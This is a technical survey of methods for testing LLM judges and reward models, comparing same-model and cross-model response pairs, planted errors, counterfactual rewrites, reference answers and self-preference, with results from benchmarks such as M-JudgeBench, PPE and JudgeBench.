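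The negative results are weaker evidence, partly because the medical study had only 100 patient descriptions. If each kind of edit changes about 10% of the answers, mostly for different patients, the margin of error on the difference is about nine percentage points. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, which would raise the baseline and hide a real effect.

These experiments edit the questions that models answer, not the responses that judges compare, but the design also suits planted errors, and the clinical study of agents' records used a simple version of it. For a reward model, subtracting the fall in reward after a harmless edit from the fall after a planted error in the same response leaves

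R(harmlessly edited response) − R(response with the error)

Instead of using the original, this comparison pairs a version containing a planted error with a paraphrase, so both texts are edited, as in RATE. For testing correctness, this has an advantage over RATE because nobody has to repair a wrong answer. Matching the number of tokens changed in the two versions isn't enough, though, because a planted error can still leave a contradiction that a paraphrase wouldn't.

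### Using imperfect rewrites in training

Developers can also train reward models on such rewrites. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) do this in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* with Crome, a method that adds two kinds of artificial pairs to ordinary preference data.

For the first kind, a language model lists the qualities of a good answer to the question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the improved version to the original, and the original to the worsened one.

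The second kind teaches the reward model what to ignore. It takes two existing answers and attaches them to an unrelated question, with a label that says they are equally good. Suppose one answer about ibuprofen includes a warning about kidney disease and the other doesn't. As answers to a question about repairing a bicycle, both are useless, so the reward model should not favour the longer one. If Δ is the difference between their rewards, the training loss for the pair is

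−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where σ is the logistic function. This loss is smallest when the two rewards are equal.

Crome doesn't correct individual rewrites for side effects. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites are imperfect and may change length or style along with the attribute. The unrelated questions partly compensate, because the same side effects then appear in pairs where neither answer should win. Using both improved and worsened versions should also help. If the two are equally common, the rewritten text wins as often as it loses, so signs of rewriting alone don't predict the label.

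The best 9-billion-parameter model trained with Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The gains were largest on safety and reasoning. On reWordBench, which alters the inputs of RewardBench without changing their meaning, Crome did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. But in a version that scores each response separately, Crome did worse than RRM on the Chat Hard section (65.8% against 69.2%).

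Srivastava and colleagues also tried paraphrases as the equal pairs. These worked better than using no equal pairs, but attaching existing answers to an unrelated question gave the best results on RewardBench. Paraphrasing can accidentally change the content that matters, which would make the "equally good" label wrong. Reusing existing answers avoids this because it requires no further rewriting.

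He and colleagues also used rewrites for training, adding the biases they had found to responses that people had rejected. This raised one reward model's score from 70.2% to 78.7% on a test of resistance to such biases. But training it on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2%, so the targeted rewrites accounted for only 2.5 of the 8.5 points.

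## Same-model and cross-model pairs compared

If cues about which model wrote a response inflate a judge's scores on cross-model pairs, the same judge should do worse on same-model pairs. Few studies have tested this by giving the same judges both kinds of pairs. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) did so in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, using M-JudgeBench, whose questions combine an image with text.

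### How M-JudgeBench builds its pairs

The 3,276 source questions include college exam questions and visual mathematics problems. Four models answered them at five temperatures, from 0.01 to 2.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 wrote short chains of reasoning, while Seed1.6-VL and GLM-4.5V wrote both short and long ones. GPT-4.1 extracted the final answers and checked them against the reference answers.

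Chen and colleagues then paired right responses with wrong ones, either from the same model or from two different models. The published percentages imply 326 same-model and 297 cross-model pairs with short reasoning, and 337 same-model and 404 cross-model pairs with long reasoning. A judge that guessed would pick the right response 50% of the time.

| Judge | Short, same-model | Short, cross-model | Long, same-model | Long, cross-model |
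|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5, thinking off | 61.0% | 72.7% | 56.7% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7% | 80.8% | 58.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.4% | 58.6% | 53.1% | 60.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.8% | 60.3% | 57.9% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 63.6% | 59.1% | 57.4% |
| Average of all 20 judges | 55.9% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 55.6% |

With short reasoning, all 20 judges did better on cross-model pairs than on same-model pairs, by 10 points on average. With long reasoning, the average gap was about one point, and six judges did better on same-model pairs. These averages are calculated from the published scores and count GPT-5 and GLM-4.5V twice, once with thinking on and once with it off.

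Judges rank similarly, but not identically, on same-model and cross-model pairs. On short reasoning, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.82. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-VL-8B score almost the same on same-model pairs but differ by 22 points on cross-model pairs.

### Author cues or more obvious errors?

The printed examples show why the gap is hard to interpret. In the same-model example, both responses come from GLM-4.5V and calculate a country's GDP in nearly the same words. The wrong response leaves out net taxes on products and gets 784,000 instead of 863,000.

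The cross-model example is a number puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro calls it fun, shows that the numbers in each shape add up to 33, and answers 6. GPT-4.1 tries several sequences that don't fit, then gives 1 as the likely answer. A judge could pick Gemini's response for its confident tone, or because GPT-4.1's reasoning visibly fails.

Either explanation could account for the smaller gap on long reasoning. Only two of the four generators wrote long responses. If those two are about equally accurate, recognising the author helps a judge little, as the author-recognition calculation showed. But in that case, their mistakes may also be equally subtle.

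Self-preference can't fully explain the gaps. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged some pairs that it had helped write, but Qwen3-VL-8B, which has the largest gap, wrote none of the responses.

Part of the gap could also come from differences in the questions, because only cross-model pairs can use questions that one model always solves and another never does.

The two responses in a same-model pair also come from different temperatures, which complicates the comparison. If the wrong response more often comes from temperature 2.0, where the wording becomes more erratic, a judge could reject it for its wording alone. This would raise same-model scores and hide part of the gap between same-model and cross-model pairs. Cross-model pairs can mix temperatures too, so a cleaner test would match the temperature within every pair.

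Most judges were also told to give only a verdict, without written reasoning, which may have made them rely more on how the responses looked. However, built-in thinking had no consistent effect. On short reasoning, it raised GLM-4.5V's scores by 4 points on same-model pairs and 9 on cross-model pairs, but lowered GPT-5's by 4 and 5 points, respectively.

Chen and colleagues' training experiments slightly support the author-cue explanation. They first trained two Qwen3-VL judges on ordinary preference pairs, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture in which about half the pairs came from a single model. The second stage raised the smaller judge's score on short same-model pairs from 56.8% to 69.0%, but its cross-model score only from 64.0% to 65.0%. The larger judge's scores rose by 9 and 3 points respectively.

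A judge that gets better at finding errors should also do better on pairs with more obvious errors. But the training may have taught the judge habits that help only on one model's responses, and simpler training on other base models didn't produce the same pattern.

### How to separate the two explanations

A third response would help. Suppose model A wrote the right response in a cross-model pair and model B the wrong one. If B also has a right response to the same question, a reward model's margin on the pair splits exactly into two parts:

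R(A right) − R(B wrong) = [R(A right) − R(B right)] + [R(B right) − R(B wrong)]

The first part of the cross-model margin compares two correct responses, so it measures the reward for A's style and other qualities besides correctness. The second part is the margin on a same-model pair, and it is larger when B's mistake is easier to see. If the rewards are 5.0 for A's correct response, 4.2 for B's correct response and 4.0 for B's wrong one, the cross-model margin is 1.0, of which 0.8 comes from the difference between the models and 0.2 from the error.

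This calculation follows from the definitions and is not a published experiment. It works only on questions that B sometimes solves. For a judge that compares responses, the tester can run all three comparisons, but the results may not add up exactly.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) has a judge read two correct transcripts, in both orders, and say which came from the more capable model. Success would show that the responses contain cues a judge can use to identify that model. To test whether a judge relies on those cues when comparing quality, the tester would have to keep the usual instruction to pick the better response.

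Measuring self-preference requires a different control, which keeps the response the same and changes the judge. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), three models each wrote answers based on retrieved documents, and all three looked for planted errors in every answer. Grok's answers were the hardest for every judge, so comparing how judges did on their own answers and on other models' answers would have mixed self-preference with difficulty. On the same answers, the error detection rate of the model that wrote them was 0.5 percentage points lower than the average of the other two, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

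### Bare answers and planted errors

M-JudgeBench also has 960 pairs in which the right response is only a final answer and the wrong one is a long argument. Seventeen of the 20 judges picked the right response less than 10% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23.3%. The highest score was 35.5%, from LLaVA-v1.6, an older model that scores close to chance on most other subsets.

Chen and colleagues interpret these results as length bias, but they used only questions on which every generator had failed. Judges may well make the same mistakes as the generators on such questions, and some of the reference answers may be wrong. A bare answer also gives the judge no reasoning to check. A tester could measure how much the wrong response's argument matters by cutting that response down to its final answer as well. If a judge then chose correctly half the time, the argument would have misled it.

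Length affects judges less uniformly when both responses contain reasoning. GPT-4.1 favored the longer response, choosing correctly in 79.4% of pairs where the correct response was longer and 33.5% where it was shorter. Qwen3-VL-4B favored the shorter one, scoring 40.3% and 76.9% respectively. After training on ordinary preference pairs, it almost always picked the shorter response, scoring 6.5% and 97.8%.

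Planted errors were far easier. In 738 pairs, both responses reach the right answer, but one contains a planted mistake in its reasoning.

| Judge | Misread image | Faulty logic | Slip, such as a misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| GLM-4.5V, thinking on | 97.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| GLM-4.5V, thinking off | 93.2% | 96.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8% | 58.4% | 41.3% |

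Gemini's score of 73.6% on same-model pairs with short reasoning shows how much harder a model's own mistakes can be to detect than planted ones. The comparison isn't exact, because Chen and colleagues planted errors only in answers to fairly easy questions. Some edits also make the response contradict itself. In one example, a family tree shows an affected daughter, but the edited response calls her a son. The rest of the response still treats her as female, so a judge could spot the error without looking at the image.

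### Which kind of pair predicts results in use?

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of pair in one benchmark, PPE, and compares the scores with the results of training. The cross-model part has 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, with responses from 20 models, labelled by visitors' votes. The same-model part is the correctness section described earlier, in which one model wrote all 32 responses to each prompt.

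They then trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model. The reward model scored 16 responses per prompt, and the copy learned to prefer the highest-scoring response to one of the other 15. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on these copies and three unmodified Llama models.

Accuracy on the cross-model pairs predicted the votes best. Accuracy on the same-model pairs also predicted them, but less well, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. When the votes were adjusted for style, cross-model accuracy predicted them slightly less well, while same-model accuracy predicted them equally well.

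This outcome favours the cross-model pairs because visitors to the same website supplied both the labels for those pairs and the final votes. Most of the training prompts also came from the same pool as those pairs. A developer who cares about correct answers would need to measure correctness after training. The correlation of 0.77 that Frick and colleagues report for their benchmark is also based on only nine models, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95.

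PPE's same-model pairs still contain a strong length cue in programming. A baseline that picks the longer response scored 31%, so always picking the shorter one would score about 69%. Only one of the 15 judges and reward models in the published comparison beat that score.

Liu and colleagues made a similar check for RM-Bench, where GPT-4o wrote both responses in most pairs. They compared four reward models' RM-Bench scores with how well a language model trained on each one's rewards did in mathematics, programming and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench and 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench.

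The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, from four reward models on three kinds of task. Results from the same model aren't independent, and even if they were, chance could easily produce the difference between the two correlations. All four models were also weak, averaging 52–60% on RM-Bench. Liu and colleagues used accuracy on hard pairs for mathematics and safety but on normal pairs for code, which may have affected the result. RM-Bench also varies style, so even a clear advantage over RewardBench wouldn't show that same-model pairs caused it.

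The evidence is stronger for best-of-N selection. *RewardBench 2* takes its responses from 20 models. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results, for which one model wrote all 16 candidates. A benchmark with responses from many models can therefore predict how well a reward model chooses among one model's responses, at least when the reward models vary widely in quality.

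Training was less predictable. In 17 runs, reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% gave similarly good results when their base model and training prompts matched those of the model being trained.

*R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that explain their verdicts and found that accuracy alone only weakly predicted training results. A score that also checked the explanations had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one benchmark, HelpSteer3. Checking a judge's reasons may therefore matter more for predicting training results than the choice between same-model and cross-model pairs.

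### Judge rankings across benchmarks

Pair type has a limited effect on how judges rank against each other. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li and colleagues ranked seven judges on six benchmarks by the share of pairs each judged correctly in both response orders. The rank correlation between two benchmarks averaged 0.87 and ranged from 0.71 to 1.00.

JudgeBench, which uses same-model pairs, produced a ranking of seven judges that had a correlation of 0.93 with MT-Bench's ranking and 0.89 with RewardBench's. A correlation of 0.93 corresponds to two swaps between neighbouring judges. The three lowest correlations, all 0.71, involve JUDGEREVA, which uses planted errors.

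This agreement is less impressive because the judges' scores on JudgeBench range from 35.7% to 86.8%, so even a crude test would put most of them in order. Judges also score higher on this measure if they ignore position, a skill that may carry over between benchmarks even if the ability to find errors doesn't. Rankings based on particular kinds of content, such as factual or logical questions, agreed less well.

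### Ranking models with imperfect verdicts

A judge can also rank models well even when most of its comparisons have no right choice. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, compare answers from 10 to 27 models on each of five benchmarks. The judge had no reference answers. They turned its verdicts into a strength θ for each model, chosen so that the probability of model i beating model j is

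1 / (1 + exp(θ_j − θ_i))

On four of the five benchmarks, the rank correlation between these strengths and the models' true accuracy was above 0.9. The fifth, SimpleQA, asks factual questions, and the judge could answer only 4.9% of them. Its comparisons still put 80% of the model pairs in the right order, compared with 62% when it graded each answer separately as right or wrong.

Averaging over many questions explains part of this. If a judge picks the more accurate model's answer 55% of the time, independently on each of 500 questions, that model has about a 99% chance of winning the majority of comparisons.

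More surprisingly, Remeli and Hardt could still rank the models fairly well using only the comparisons in which both answers were right or both were wrong, which made up almost 60% of the total. The share of model pairs in the wrong order rose from about 10% to 16%. More accurate models therefore tend to write answers that judges prefer even when correctness doesn't distinguish the two answers, as the author-cue explanation requires.

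One such cue is text that continues after the final answer. Remeli and Hardt added repeated text to one answer in each of 500 pairs and had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, judge them. The chance that o3 picked the first answer fell from 65% to 29% when that answer contained the repetition, and rose to 81% when the second answer did. When exactly one answer was right, the repetition had little or no effect. A judge may therefore be unaffected by such a cue when it can find the error, although o3 is a stronger judge than most of those tested on M-JudgeBench.

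Remeli and Hardt's rankings included only models at least one percentage point apart in accuracy, though they found that this restriction made little difference. They also didn't test models trained to win comparisons, and a developer could remove repetition from a model's answers without making any of them more accurate.

### Choosing a design

The choice of pairs depends on what the tester wants to know about the judge.

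| Design | What it holds fixed | What still varies | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model pairs | The question | Author, style, length, and how obvious each model's errors are | Can the judge rank different models? |
| Same-model pairs | The question and the generator | Length, method and confidence; the generator also determines which questions are usable | Can the judge pick the best of several answers from one model? |
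| Planted errors | The question and, with a small edit, nearly all the text | Traces of the edit, and how closely the errors resemble real ones | Which kinds of error does the judge miss? |
| Counterfactual rewrites, including style rewrites | The question and, if the rewrite works, everything except one attribute | The rewriter's unintended changes | How much does one attribute, such as length, sway the judge? |

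## What judges respond to when they choose

A judge can pick the right response because it worked out the answer, because it spotted a mistake, or because the right response looked better. Its accuracy doesn't show which of these happened. Researchers have tried to tell them apart by comparing how well models answer questions with how well they judge responses to the same questions, giving judges the correct answer, checking their explanations, and hiding the question.

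### Two meanings of "attending"

Saying that a judge "attends to length" can mean that its choice changes when the length changes, or that the network puts a lot of attention weight on certain words. Each claim needs its own evidence.

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, for the token it is working on, the network gives that token and every earlier one a score s and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

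w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

It then adds up w_j × v_j over all these tokens, where v_j is a list of numbers computed from token j, and passes the sum on. A large weight therefore has little effect if v_j is close to zero, or if later layers cancel what it added. The weights show where a network could have taken information from, but not whether the verdict depends on that information.

Changing a feature of a response can show whether the judge's choice depends on it. Suppose two responses differ only in one word, "usually" or "always", and swapping these words reverses the verdict. The choice then depends on the word, whatever the attention weights are. The reason is still unclear, because the judge may be using knowledge of the fact or may just penalize absolute claims.

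### Three ways to reach the right choice

If one response works out 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 = 408 and the other as 340 + 68 = 418, a judge could do the multiplication itself and pick the response with the matching answer. It could also read the working and notice that 340 + 68 is not 418, or pick whichever response sounds more confident. These methods lead to different results on the pairs described so far.

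| How the judge chooses | Same-model pairs | Planted errors | Style rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the question and matches the answer | Right mainly on questions it can solve | Right if the error changes the final answer, guessing if it doesn't | Same verdict |
| Finds the flaw in the argument | Right where the flaw is visible, including on some questions it can't solve | Right, and able to name the error | Same verdict, unless the rewrite hides the flaw |
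| Reads a surface cue | Right as often as the cue goes with correctness | Near chance, unless the edit leaves traces | Verdict follows the style |

Most judges probably respond to a mixture of final answers, mistakes elsewhere in the response, and surface cues. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the response without the planted mistake in over 90% of M-JudgeBench pairs where both responses reach the right answer, so it can't have relied only on matching final answers. Some verdicts also change when only the style changes, which shows that surface cues matter too.

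### Solving and judging on JudgeBench

Tan and colleagues had four models answer the questions behind JudgeBench's 350 pairs and compared each model's solving score with its score as a judge. Each cell gives the solving score first and the judging score second.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.6% | 53.1 / 54.1% | 58.9 / 75.0% | 73.8 / 59.5% | 54.6 / 56.6% |
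| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3% | 62.2 / 66.3% | 60.7 / 66.1% | 88.1 / 64.3% | 64.6 / 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 / 55.8% | 63.3 / 54.1% | 67.9 / 69.6% | 66.7 / 50.0% | 57.7 / 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4% | 42.9 / 42.9% | 37.5 / 64.3% | 64.3 / 26.2% | 40.3 / 47.1% |

The published table appears to swap Llama's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics, because the scores correspond to whole numbers of questions only in the order given above.

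Tan and colleagues conclude that judging ability is highly correlated with solving ability. Three of the four models have similar overall scores for judging and solving, but the results differ by category. All four models solved more coding questions than they judged correctly. Claude solved 37 of the 42 and judged only 27 of the pairs correctly, so on at least ten questions it wrote a working program but failed to identify one.

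One likely reason is that programs are harder to match against the judge's own solution. A judge that has solved a mathematics problem only has to compare its answer with the answers in the two responses. Two correct programs can look very different, so a judge that has written its own program still has to work out what the programs in the two responses do.

In mathematics, by contrast, GPT-4o solved 33 of the 56 questions and judged 42 of the pairs correctly, so it judged at least nine pairs correctly on questions it had failed to solve when asked directly. It may have found flaws in the wrong responses, followed a surface cue or guessed correctly. It may also have solved some of the questions while judging, since a model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

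Equal scores don't mean equal ability either, because guessing succeeds more often on some tasks than on others. A model that guesses among ten options is right 10% of the time, while a judge choosing between two responses can score up to 50% by guessing.

### Why similar averages are not enough

Claude solved 226 of the 350 questions and judged 225 pairs correctly, but the pairs it judged correctly could still come largely from different questions than the ones it solved. The table shows three sets of results that would all give Claude's published category scores.

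| Relation between solving and judging | Solved, judged right | Solved, judged wrong | Not solved, judged right | Not solved, judged wrong | Judging accuracy on unsolved questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest possible overlap | 216 | 10 | 9 | 115 | 7% |
| No relation within a category | 145 | 81 | 80 | 44 | 64% |
| Least possible overlap | 101 | 125 | 124 | 0 | 100% |

If Claude judges by solving the question and matching the answer, its results should look like the top row, perhaps with a few more lucky guesses. The averages can't rule out the other two rows. A tester needs the four counts for each judge, which requires recording whether the model solved each question and whether it judged the pair correctly.

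Even the top row wouldn't prove that the judge solves the questions as it judges, because a model is more likely to solve easy questions, and their wrong answers may also be easier to spot. The tester should compare questions of similar difficulty, such as those that about the same number of other models solve. Having the model attempt each question several times would also help, because with only one attempt, a question it solves half the time ends up in either group by chance.

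### Giving the judge an answer

A more direct test keeps the question and responses fixed and changes whether the judge has a reference answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, did this with questions mostly on business and finance. Finance professionals wrote 160 of the questions, with full reference answers. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after finding that 15 of GPT-4's 40 reference answers were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

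Six models answered the questions, and experts marked the responses. Five of the models then judged pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, either with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written reference. The table gives their agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the chance level. The figures come from the first version of the study.

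| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own answer | Could answer: human answer | Couldn't answer: no reference | Couldn't answer: own answer | Couldn't answer: human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
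| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, giving it a correct reference raised its agreement from 0.28 to 0.80. Only the reference had changed, so the low agreement came mostly from GPT-4o not knowing the answer, and reading the two arguments for flaws did not make up for that.

More surprisingly, on questions GPT-4o could answer, giving it its own correct answer raised agreement from 0.51 to 0.78. If it had already been solving each question and comparing the responses with its answer, this should have changed little. The judges could reason before giving a verdict, but apparently they often didn't use their ability to solve the question. Part of the gain may come from questions that GPT-4o solves only some of the time, since the reference was a successful attempt.

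Without a reference, most judges still did somewhat better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. They may have found some flaws. But the two responses in each pair came from different models, so cues about which model wrote each response could also explain this result.

Judges also follow references that are wrong. Krumdick and colleagues tested different references on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question and 0.21 with one that people had edited to be wrong. The judges occasionally identified the error and disregarded the reference, but they usually marked correct responses as incorrect. GPT-4o's own answers, once experts had confirmed them, worked about as well as human-written references (0.61 against 0.69, not a significant difference).

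This shows that judges can match answers when given one, but the gain from GPT-4o's own answers suggests that they often don't do so unprompted.

### Questions no judge can solve by reading

Stronger judges still depend on reference answers when they can't work out the answer themselves. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, used 755 questions about solar cells made of perovskite, a class of crystal. Many ask for values such as the median efficiency of a group of devices, which the researchers computed from a database of 45,441 device records. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B answered every question, and 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct. Judges marked each answer correct or incorrect.

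| Judge | With the reference answer | With retrieved passages | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.4% (0.98) | 86.1% (0.58) | 84.9% (0.56) |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.4% (0.67) | 67.7% (0.23) | 55.2% (0.09) |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% (0.62) | 70.5% (0.25) | 49.2% (0.11) |

The percentages show agreement with the computed answers, with kappa in brackets. A judge that rejected everything would agree 79.6% of the time, so 84.9% is only 5.3 points better than that. On questions about comparisons and trends, Opus did little or no better than chance without a reference, with a kappa of at most 0.09. Giving it the reference raised kappa to at least 0.90.

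Retrieved passages hardly helped Opus, because eight passages aren't enough to establish a statistic that depends on hundreds of papers. They helped the two smaller judges more, though both still judged poorly.

Without references, the smaller judges seem to have judged answers by their plausibility. One of the six systems had no access to the literature and got 4.2% of its answers right. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of the system's wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%, and both ranked this system first. The system was itself Qwen3-14B, so self-preference could have influenced that judge, but it doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B accepted even more of the wrong answers.

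### Finding the flaw without knowing the answer

One of the six systems could also query the database. With only the question and the answer, Opus accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers. With retrieved passages, the queries and their results as well, it accepted 26.0%. With the reference answer, it accepted 0.8%.

Opus's notes suggest that some of the improvement came from finding flaws. It noticed that some queries computed a mean when the question asked for a median, and that others filtered for tin-based cells but also let in cells made of tin and lead. Spotting such mistakes doesn't require knowing the right number. But Opus also saw the query results, so it could catch some errors just by comparing the stated number with the result.

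Another way to check whether a judge found the real error is to grade its explanation. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li and colleagues had each judge write two to four sentences of reasoning before its verdict. When the verdict was right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the explanation and passed it only if it named the planted error. Explanations that gave only general praise for the better answer, or named a different error instead, failed.

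Of 700 sampled explanations, 100 from each of the seven judges, 622 (89%) passed. On the 245 items that at least one judge had got wrong, pass rates ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are too imprecise to rank the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash's interval runs from 11% to 78%, and its rate is consistent with 4 of 9 explanations passing.

Grading explanations only when the verdict is correct also makes weak judges look better than they are. On the hard items, GPT-4o mini named the error in 75.0% of its graded explanations, but its verdicts were rarely correct. Li and colleagues estimate that it gave both a correct verdict and a supporting explanation on 20.3% of items, compared with 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

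### How far to trust graded explanations

Li and colleagues had one person check 120 of the grades, including all 78 failures. The person agreed with 110. In the other ten cases, the grader had failed an explanation that the person thought should pass, and six of the ten concerned omissions. Counting those ten as passes raises the overall pass rate from 89% to 90%. The person found no errors among the 42 passes, but with so small a sample, up to about 7% of all passes could still be wrong, which would lower the true rate to about 84%.

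The person could see the grader's label before deciding, which probably raised the agreement. GPT-4o graded the same explanations and agreed with the person 85.8% of the time.

The grader's task was also easier than it would be with natural mistakes, because it was told which answer was wrong and what kind of error to look for. For pairs from other benchmarks, Li and colleagues told it to pass any specific, substantive reason for preferring the right response. A grader that can't find the real error may then pass an explanation that only sounds plausible, and the human check didn't cover these pairs.

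Even a perfect grader could not establish whether finding the error caused the judge's choice. If two answers share most of their text, the error is the most obvious difference between them. A judge that picked the right answer because of its tone could still point to the error when asked for reasons.

Editing the response would be a better test. If a judge's stated reason for rejecting an answer is that the answer left out the warning about kidney disease, the tester can add the warning, change nothing else, and show the pair again. If the missing warning drove the choice, the judge's preference should weaken or disappear. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead would show how much any edit shifts the preference.

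### Taking away the question

A judge that solves the question needs to see it. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question from the input of reward models that score mathematics solutions. They also replaced the question with one from another problem, or cut out half of the solution.

In one experiment, a Llama model with one billion parameters wrote eight solutions per problem, and a reward model chose one. The figures are the average accuracy of the chosen solutions across four sets of problems. Both reward models are based on Llama 3.1 8B.

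| What the reward model saw | Trained to score whole solutions | Trained to score each step |
|---|---|---|
| Question and solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Solution with the wrong question | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| No reward model, one solution per problem | 24.8% | 24.8% |

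For one generator, removing the question reduced the gain from selection, compared with using no reward model, from 10.4 points to 7.4. That loss of about 30% is sizeable, though Xu and colleagues describe the effect of removing the question as minor. For a stronger generator, a Qwen mathematics model, removing the question made almost no difference, but selection had added at most three points to begin with.

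These reward models evidently don't have to solve the stated problem to pick better solutions. A reader can find many flaws without the question, including arithmetic errors, because a solution usually repeats the important numbers. The reward models may have detected such errors, or they may have preferred solutions that looked tidy and complete.

Rewards changed most when Xu and colleagues cut everything but the final answer. This is also evidence against the idea that reward models solve the problem and compare answers, since a model that had solved the problem could check the final answer without the working. But a bare answer is an unusual input for a reward model trained on full solutions, and that alone could change its scores. The same problem applies to the bare answers that judges rejected on M-JudgeBench.

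Giving the reward models the wrong question removed the whole benefit of selection. Changing the numbers in the question also shifted the rewards a lot, especially on simple word problems. This shows that the models compare the solution with the question when they have one. Xu and colleagues take it as a sign that reward models check consistency rather than causal correctness, but a good checker should also react to the change, because a solution that uses different numbers from the question is wrong.

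A judge that has a reference answer may hardly need the question, because it could simply match the answer to the reference. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) tested this with 330 answers that people had graded. On a lenient measure, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the human grades on 272 answers without the question and 280 with it. On a stricter measure, the figures were 165 and 179.

### Attention weights and self-preference

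In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a cause of self-preference in the attention weights of two judges, Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. Both models judged pairs containing one response from each. The researchers averaged the attention weight over all the tokens of a response in each layer.

Both judges gave more weight to the instruction-trained model's responses. Each also gave more weight to its own responses than the other judge gave to them. Chen and colleagues suggest that this extra weight contributes to self-preference.

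Their own figures give reason for doubt. They measure self-preference by how much more often a judge picks its own response than a panel of three other models picks that same response. The instruction-trained judge picked its own response 82.0% of the time and the panel picked it 81.8% of the time, which is practically no self-preference. For the judge without instruction training, the rates were 43.8% and 18.2%. Only this second judge showed a clear self-preference, though both had the extra attention.

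Even that gap may come from the untrained judge being bad at telling the responses apart, rather than from self-preference. A judge that guessed at random would pick its own response 50% of the time, which would be an even larger gap from the panel rate of 18.2%.

Averaging over tokens is also a problem because it spreads a longer response's weight over more tokens. If a 100-token response gets 30% of the total weight, it averages 0.3% per token. A 200-token response that gets 40% averages only 0.2% per token, so it looks less attended to even though it got more weight in total.

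Chen and colleagues also changed the text, which tests more directly what the choice depends on. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both responses in a single style. In one comparison, this reduced Llama 3.1 8B's measured self-preference, the gap between how often Llama and the panel chose Llama's responses, from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Llama picked its own response about as often after the rewrite (49.8%) as before (49.5%). The gap shrank because the rewrite made the responses more alike in the panel's view, and the panel chose Llama's 42.6% of the time instead of 30.8%.

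To show that attention causes self-preference, researchers would have to reduce the judge's attention weights on its own response and see whether it picks that response less often. For comparison, they could reduce the weights on the other response by the same amount.

Studies of how a network represents correctness internally also need to test whether the judge's verdict depends on that representation. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers inside the network to predict whether a response is right. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the verdict may not depend on it. To find out, researchers can alter those numbers so that the probe classifies a right response as wrong, then check whether the judge's verdict changes more often than it does after a random alteration of the same size.
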